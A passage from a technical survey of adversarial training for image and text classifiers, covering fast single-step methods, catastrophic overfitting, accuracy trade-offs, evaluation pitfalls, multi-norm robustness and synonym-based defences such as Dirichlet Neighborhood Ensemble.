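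| "Free" training | 1 | None | 1.40 GB | 33 min |
| Single step, random start | 2 | None | 1.39 GB | 32 min |
| Single step with GradAlign | 2, plus a gradient penalty | None | 2.01 GB | 94 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | K + 1 | None | 1.39 GB | 117 min |

PGD needs no more memory than a single-step attack because each step reuses the memory of the previous one. Some faster methods need more. One that starts each attack from earlier perturbations used 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.56 GB for plain FGSM training.

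### Reusing gradients

The backward run that computes the gradient for the parameters can also produce the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training uses both:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradients for the parameters and the pixels in one backward run.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it, keeping the perturbation within the budget.
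4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then use the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

The method trains on each minibatch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. Each image therefore gets several consecutive attack steps but appears in fewer epochs. A large m lowers clean accuracy even when training includes no attack.

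| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Shafahi and colleagues used free training to train an ImageNet network in about two days on four GPUs, and the network kept 40% accuracy under PGD. Earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet. However, free training does not fully match the best PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack for free training and 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging.

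### Single-step training with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, which many researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They first change every pixel by a random amount within the budget, then take one FGSM step and cut back any change that exceeds the budget. The attack and the update take one pass each, so an epoch takes about as long as two epochs of ordinary training.

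On CIFAR-10, when FGSM started from the clean image, the network ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes on one GPU, whereas Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With these changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single-step attack instead made training only about 2.8 times faster. PGD training also reached a higher robust accuracy, 50.69%, when it ran for longer.

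On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, single-step training's robust accuracy was about a point lower (30.18% against 31.08%) and its clean accuracy about five points lower (55.45% against 60.42%).

### Catastrophic overfitting in a training log

Single-step training can fail suddenly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and also affects PGD training.

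A log that tracks only the training attack gives no sign of trouble, because the network seems to be getting better at resisting it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The changes between two neighbouring checkpoints were as follows:

| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
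|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when the two attacks push an image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. An epoch has about 380 batches in this setup, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss the warning.

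A weak PGD attack can miss the failure. When Pan used only three steps of 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% as real robustness disappeared. Wong and colleagues recommend testing one batch of training images with five-step PGD after every epoch and stopping when accuracy drops. Stopping in time left the network trained with FGSM starting from the clean image with 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero.

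### What causes the collapse?

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. Suppose instead that the loss along the attack direction is 1 at the clean image, rises to 4 after five brightness steps, and falls to 0.5 after eight. FGSM jumps to eight and finds a harmless image, while PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. A network trained on FGSM images can therefore lower its training loss by learning a loss curve of this shape, without becoming robust.

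Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse in robustness by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients stopped aligning when robustness collapsed. The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep or very large network.

Pan's measurements help explain why training does not recover. He gradually changed the parameters from their running average to their values after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Since the loss hardly changes along this path, its gradient does little to push the parameters back.

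Another explanation, from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), is that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that produces a particular answer. FGSM perturbations depend on the correct label, so they can reveal it, and stored adversarial copies may too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible, since a network that can read the label from the perturbation has less need for the object's features.

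In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at which images start the collapse. They divided every batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Doubling it for the most confident group did not cause catastrophic overfitting, but doubling it for the least confident group, whose images the network mostly misclassified, tended to. An attack on a misclassified image pushes it further towards the wrong answer, so training amplifies an existing error. This fits Pan's results, in which the images that lost robustness first tended to be those whose correct class had only a small lead.

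### Which remedies work?

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into those that add random noise, penalise unwanted behaviour in the loss, adapt the attack's step size, or choose better starting points. Pan and Yao compared several of them. For every method, they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which limits the effect of a collapse late in training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
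|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 32 |
| FGSM with larger random noise | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 |
| Start from earlier perturbations | 49.89% | 44 |
| LIET, which removes label information | 49.99% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 |

A random start is unreliable. Its score in the table had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it fails completely at a budget of 10/255. Wong and colleagues had credited its success to more varied training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to use the full budget in every pixel, which removed that variety, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50.5%.

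Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, a pixel that starts at +5 and moves down ends at −5, short of the limit of −8. The average size is equivalent to about 7 per pixel, and plain FGSM with a step of 7 worked almost as well (45.35% compared with 45.60%, both with early stopping). A smaller perturbation keeps the attack where the loss is closer to linear, but it also means the model trains against a weaker attack.

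GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) penalizes differences between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. It also prevents the collapse at larger budgets, but training requires differentiating the gradients in the penalty again. As a result, GradAlign took about 10 hours on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 8 for PGD training. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) halved GradAlign's training time by comparing the network's outputs instead of its gradients, and reported better results. They also found that adding noise to the image was enough without any comparison.

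Zhao and colleagues set each image's perturbation budget by the model's confidence. In a batch of 128 images, the model is least confident about roughly eight, which get a budget of 4/255, and most confident about another eight or so, which get 12/255. The rest keep 8/255. For misclassified images, the method raises the target for the correct class and lowers it for the most likely wrong class. A further penalty keeps the outputs stable.

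On CIFAR-10, the method reached 60.44% accuracy under ten-step PGD, about four points more than the best earlier fast method in the paper's comparison. Under AutoAttack it reached 48.08%, slightly below an earlier method's 48.94%. The method appears to prevent the collapse, but its large gain under PGD does not extend to stronger attacks.

Pan's remedy uses the running average of the parameters, whose accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. After each epoch, Pan measures PGD accuracy on held-out images and replaces the current parameters with the average if accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined this with a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 1.05 hours of training. PGD training with weight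 averaging took about two hours to reach almost the same accuracy.

Two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none collapsed with them, but only one of the four runs used the resets, so the direct evidence for them is thin. Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The threshold also matters, because in the run that needed resets, setting it at ten points instead of eight left a final accuracy of 7.94%. The resets fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too.

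### How much clean accuracy is lost?

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel collected the missing figures for 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings from published papers and public model collections. He subtracted these ordinary accuracies from the robust models' clean accuracies. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

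| Benchmark | Models | Same or similar network | Exactly the same network | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a similar network is the most useful, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data. Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but 94 of the matches are proxies, which are related networks used when a design has no published ordinary accuracy. For instance, a 40-layer wide network stands in for the 70-layer one that many robust models use.

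The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is doubtful because of the proxies. Bunzel lists the top CIFAR-100 model at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% for the proxy. He gives exactly the same figure for that proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A comparable wide network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 5.6 points. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten models.

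The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the average of all 98. On ImageNet, average clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for 2019 models to 77.35% for 2024 models. Newer network designs probably contributed to the increase, so it does not measure progress in training methods alone. Only two of the 184 matched models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

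### Is the loss unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in which the trade-off is inherent. To see how this can happen, suppose an input has one strong value, 1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 3,072 weak values, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a variance of 1. The average of the weak values gives the right label almost every time, because the noise cancels.

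An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can shift every weak value from an average of 0.1 to −0.1, so that together they look exactly like those of the other class. The strong value keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that value is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. The weak values disagree with the strong one on 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak values in at least four-fifths of those cases. Because the attacker can create this disagreement at will, that classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19%, regardless of how much data it has or how it is trained.

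The example proves that a conflict can exist, but not that photographs have this structure. Some evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that they don't. Hagai and Weiss's nearest-neighbour classifier was both accurate and robust on all the training images, so the classes in those images do not overlap at the usual budget. Training on generated images also raised both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in accuracy.

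Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), whom Bunzel cites for the opposing view, argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Adversarial training usually teaches a classifier to predict the original label at every point within the perturbation budget. If the true probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 within that range, a classifier that reports both probabilities correctly has a higher loss where the probability is 0.6. Comparing each prediction with the true probability at that point removes the conflict, because the correct probabilities then minimise both the clean and the robust error. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so training has to estimate them.

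Recent experiments suggest that current training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of less than 0.8/255 can cause it to misclassify. Using smaller perturbations on these images during training barely affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while using them on the other images made the network much less robust. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that halving the perturbation budget for the images with the lowest confidence raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points.

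Wang and colleagues used weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary. They also made two augmented versions of each image, attacked both, and mixed the results. They trained the network so that its prediction for the mixed image matched its predictions for the two unattacked versions, mixed in the same proportions. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% with PGD training to 83.69%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. Bunzel lists the same network at 93.02% after ordinary training, so the method recovered less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training.

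## Does the protection hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

An attacker may defeat the protection by searching the same perturbation budget better than the training attack did, or by changing the input in a way the budget didn't cover. Adversarial training protects fairly well against better searches, but much less well against new kinds of change.

### Better searches within the budget

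For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found within the same budget. The two figures differ for only four of the 38 models in the CIFAR-100 table, and for three of those the difference is at most 0.11 points. One of those three is the network trained with 50 million generated images, where a newer attack lowered accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

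The exception is the copy of that network with MeanSparse added. Its score fell from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under an attack that accounted for the added operation, so the apparent 2.1-point gain was not real. The operation may even make the network slightly less robust. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, another MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it builds on.

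MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's features. Suppose a feature averages 2 on the training data, and the operation replaces any value between 1.7 and 2.3 with exactly 2. This removes small perturbations, as intended. But the result is also constant over that range, so its gradient is zero, and a gradient attack cannot detect that pushing the value past 2.3 would have an effect. The adapted attack runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if the operation were a smooth function.

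*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that such tests are needed because researchers have designed and tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so even the best may work poorly on a new one. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

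Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, rather than reporting accuracy under the single most successful attack. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on eight images, so robust accuracy is at most 20%.

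Methods that alter only the training data are easier to test against new attacks, because they produce an ordinary network with no extra component that could block an attack's gradients. A classifier that looks up similar training examples for every new input does have such a component, so testing it requires an attack designed for the lookup.

### Checks for gradient masking

Training alone can also produce gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. Researchers usually check for this when they introduce a new method. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, checks for three of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. The table gives further checks from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) and *Efficient and Effective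 Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022).

| Check | Result that should raise doubts |
|---|---|
| Run an attack that needs no gradient | It fools clearly more images than gradient attacks |
| Enlarge the budget | The loss under FGSM stops rising steadily |
| Go from 500 to 1,000 attack steps | Accuracy is still falling |
| Rescale the output scores before attacking | Accuracy drops |
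| Plot the loss around an image | The surface is jagged |

Failing a check for gradient masking is good evidence that something is wrong with the robustness measurement. Masking can take forms that the checks miss, so passing them is weaker evidence that the measurement is sound. Passing is also little indication of how robust the model is. Mixup networks, for example, pass some of these checks and still fail under multi-step attacks.

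Careless testing can also inflate a score. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame many unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computing. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions so that researchers can choose an effective one.

### From one norm to another

Most of the results so far are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, as measured by the ℓ∞ norm. Other attacks commonly limit the ℓ2 norm, which is the perturbation's length, or the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 can change 12 values from darkest to brightest, or all 3,072 values by about 1/255 each. Changing every value by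 the full ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ1 norm of about 96. The ℓ1 budget therefore allows less total change than the ℓ∞ budget but much larger changes to individual values.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against each of three norms and tested each network against all three. The last column counts only images the network classified correctly under every attack.

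| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gives considerable protection against ℓ2 attacks but almost none against ℓ1 attacks. A linear classifier with weights w shows why. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts its score by ε∞ · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The worst ℓ1 perturbation puts its whole budget ε₁ on the inputs with the largest absolute weights and shifts the score by ε₁ · max|wᵢ|.

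In the earlier example, where all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, the ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by 0.96 and the ℓ1 attack shifts it by 0.12. Now suppose 30 weights have size 0.5 and the rest are zero. The ℓ∞ shift falls to 0.47, so ℓ∞ training would favour this classifier if both gave the same scores on clean images. But the ℓ1 shift rises to 6, 50 times as large as before.

An ℓ1 attack doesn't always need large changes to single values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each value while keeping the total budget the same. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network they tested, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or lower. Results were less uniform for adversarially trained networks.

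For ℓ∞ training, some difference is to be expected. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network kept 48.1% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, but 6.3% under the ℓ1 attack. An ℓ1 perturbation that changes no value by more than 8/255 is also within the ℓ∞ budget. So if the ℓ∞ attack found nearly all the images that could be misclassified within its budget, the ℓ1 attack needed to change some value by more than 8/255 on at least about 42% of the images.

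### Training against several norms at once

The most direct remedy is to run all three attacks on every training image and train on the attacked version with the highest loss. Other methods average the three losses, or pick one norm at random for each batch. Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, uses only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, one per batch. The results below use the same kind of network as before. An epoch of training against ℓ∞ alone took 151 seconds.

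| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Average of three | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Worst of three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, training on the worst of the three attacks raises accuracy against all three together from 6.3% to 44.0%. It lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.6 points, and takes three times the computing. E-AT takes little more time than ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy against the three attacks together is 1.6 points lower than with training on the worst attack.

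E-AT can leave out ℓ2 because, for a linear classifier, protection against the other two norms implies it. Suppose an image's score is a distance m from zero, and neither an ℓ∞ nor an ℓ1 attack can shift it by more than m. Then ‖w‖₁ is at most m/ε∞ and the largest weight is at most m/ε₁. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the product of these two numbers, so no ℓ2 perturbation can change the answer if its length is less than

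√(ε₁ · ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

which is more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein only conjecture that deep networks behave in roughly the same way, but E-AT's 66.4% under ℓ2 attacks supports them. It is close to the 68.7% from training against ℓ2 directly.

A network that already resists attacks in one norm can quickly learn to resist attacks in the others. Three epochs of E-AT raised a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under all three attacks from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under all three attacks from 0.0% to 21.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.0%.

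In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce the loss of ℓ∞ robustness during this kind of fine-tuning. Their method penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of an image when the network classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly. This raised accuracy under all three attacks from 51.6% to 53.3% on the large CIFAR-10 network. On an ImageNet transformer, the same measure rose from 23.4% to 29.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.0%. When they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the gain over the worst-of-three method was only 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

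Training against several norms also helps somewhat against attacks that are not defined by a norm. Croce and Hein tested wide 28-layer networks on eight attacks not used in training, including visible patches, altered image borders, and fog or snow that an attacker optimises.

| Training | Average over eight attacks | All eight | Everyday damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
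| ℓ∞ | 30.5% | 2.0% | 72.6% |
| ℓ2 | 29.6% | 4.5% | 79.2% |
| E-AT | 40.4% | 15.9% | 71.3% |

E-AT was the most robust of these, but an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would still succeed on 84% of images. Its advantage also disappeared on everyday damage such as blur and noise, which is not chosen to fool the model. Conversely, Jiang and Singh found that a network designed for everyday damage had 91.1% accuracy on damaged images but 0.0% against their own set of unfamiliar attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers both attacks and everyday damage in one benchmark, with 23 types of perturbation on six datasets.

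### Do more data and larger networks help?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether scale alone protects against changes with no size limit. They tested 36 image models whose training was not adversarial. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The team made six kinds of change to ImageNet pictures:

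- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles laid over the picture;
- semi-transparent masks made of nested polygons, in varying shapes and opacities;
- a new background, either black or random noise, behind the main object;
- everyday damage such as noise, blur and weather, at five levels of severity;
- paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object.

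All six are black-box changes, meaning they use no information about the model. They test how well a model classifies unfamiliar images, but not how well it would withstand an attacker searching for its weaknesses. The attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it, averaged over the six kinds. The artistic versions have no matching originals, so the team estimated their rate from ordinary images of the same classes.

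Zimmerli and colleagues fitted one formula for data and another for model size, with the rate in percent:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in training data was therefore associated with a rate about 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so each formula includes some of the other variable's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the reduction per tenfold increase was 12.53 points for size but only 0.46 for data. By the joint formula, a thousand times as many images would lower the rate by 1.4 points.

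Comparisons within one network design suggest that the joint formula underestimates the effect of more training data. Two versions of the image model BEiTv2 differed in whether their final training used 1.2 million or about 14 million images. The larger set lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, whereas the formula predicts a drop of half a percentage point. For a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images lowered the rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. These are only two pairs, but neither has the confound.

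The choice of images also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. The closest competitors from outside its family trained on about 155 times as much data. However, one CLIP model trained on filtered images did poorly under heavy masks, though it did well on colour changes. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

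### New shapes but not new colours

To test augmentation directly, the team then fine-tuned three copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for three epochs, with polygon masks on half of the images. The first copy trained on one mask shape in one colour scheme, the second on the same shape in two colour schemes, and the third on random shapes in two colour schemes.

All three fine-tuned copies of the network learned to handle new shapes. Masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons fooled the original network on 38.7% and 46.8% of images, but each copy on less than 16%. The protection also carried over to rotated masks and to masks twice as opaque. It carried over less well to new colours, and all three copies did worse on a colour scheme missing from their training, especially the copy trained on only one scheme. More varied training reduced this problem but did not remove it. Accuracy on clean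 images fell from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%.

Six people took a simpler version of the test, with ten classes and 25 images at each level of opacity. Under the most opaque mask, they were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 26.2% for the original. The fine-tuned network came close to human accuracy but, unlike the people, it had trained on the same colours.

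### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

If adversarial training taught networks to recognise objects as people do, its protection should extend well beyond the perturbations used in training. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) tested this with four ImageNet classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They used an image generator and a gradient-free search to make pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, with one confidently answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten judgments for each of the 1,008 pictures.

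Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The test's design partly explains this result. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored at least 85.5%. The experiment shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but it exaggerates how much the four differ from people overall.

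A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often.

Reznik and colleagues point out that this is not a failure of robustness in the usual sense. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and its objective does not specify where the boundaries between classes should lie beyond that distance. They did not test ordinarily trained networks on the same pictures, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial training brings those boundaries closer to human ones.

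## How do these methods work on text, where inputs are words?

An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step in 255, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. The attacker has to replace the word or misspell it, and either change can alter the sentence's meaning. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that text models are sensitive to tokenization, which is how software splits text into pieces. Gradients are also harder to use, because usually no word lies exactly in the direction they indicate.

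Most research on text classifiers therefore replaces the perturbation budget with synonym sets, which are fixed groups of words with similar meanings. The attacker may swap any word for another in its set, as long as the correct label stays the same.

### Word vectors and synonym sets

A text classifier first turns each word into a word vector, a list of numbers learned so that words with similar uses lie close together. GloVe, a widely used public collection, has versions with 300 numbers per word. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) adjusted the vectors so that close neighbours are synonyms, then used each word's eight nearest neighbours as its synonyms. The adjustment matters because words with similar uses can have different meanings. One attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary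 Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in a news item, which changed a fact.

Even short synonym lists give an attacker a huge number of options. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average for a film review at 6¹⁰⁸ combinations, or about 10⁸⁴. Attacks search only a small part of this space:

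- The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and evolves it towards a wrong answer.
- PWWS ranks the words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them one at a time.
- TextFooler also starts with the most important words, and looks for similar words that fit the grammar.

All three use the classifier's output scores and need no gradients.

### A hull around one word

Word vectors allow one method to combine perturbation, mixing and neighbours. A word's neighbours are its synonyms, and weighted averages of their vectors fill the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Gradient-based methods can search this region because it is continuous.

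Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, and "film" has three synonyms:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| film | (0, 0) |
| movie | (2, 1) |
| feature | (1, 2) |
| picture | (4, 4) |

The hull is the four-sided shape with these points as corners. Any weights that are at least zero and add up to 1 give a point in the hull. For example, weights of 0.4 for "film", 0.3 for "movie", 0.1 for "feature" and 0.2 for "picture" give the point (1.5, 1.3), which corresponds to no word.

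To search the hull, a program gives each word an unrestricted number η and turns these numbers into weights:

weight of word j = exp(ηⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ηₖ)

If all four numbers are 0, every weight is 0.25 and the point is (1.75, 1.75). If the gradient shows that moving towards "picture" raises the loss, the program increases that word's number. When that number reaches 2 and the others are still 0, the weight of "picture" is 0.71 and the point is about (3.1, 3.1). The formula keeps every point inside the hull, so the search doesn't need the projection step that PGD uses.

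### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou and colleagues' method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), trains on such points as follows:

1. For each word in a sentence, collect its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms.
2. Draw random weights and replace the word's vector with the weighted average.
3. Change the weights in three gradient steps that make the correct label less likely.
4. Train on the sentences from every step, with the original label.

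DNE draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends mixup's Beta distribution from two weights to any number. The distribution's parameter, like mixup's α, controls how thoroughly the vectors mix. Unlike mixup, DNE never mixes labels, because all the words in a hull should mean the same thing.

Including synonyms of synonyms in training prepares the classifier for text that an attacker has already changed. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "picture", the classifier receives only "picture". It makes 16 copies of the text, moves every word vector to a random point in that word's own hull, and averages the predictions, giving confident ones more weight. Some of the points sampled around "picture" may fall outside the hull of "film", and training on the wider hull covers more of them.

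Zhou and colleagues tested DNE on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News, a set of short news items on four topics. The table gives their results for an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The interval method puts a box around each word's synonyms and computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for all inputs inside the boxes.

| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, genetic | AG News, clean | AG News, genetic |
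|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 9.8% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% | 92.1% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.3% | 84.0% | 77.9% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% | 91.9% | 89.5% |

The random-synonym method also averaged several predictions at test time, but it gave little protection against the genetic attack on IMDB. As with pixel noise, random changes rarely produce the combinations that an attacker looks for. Reviews are also about six times as long as news items, which gives the attacker more words to change.

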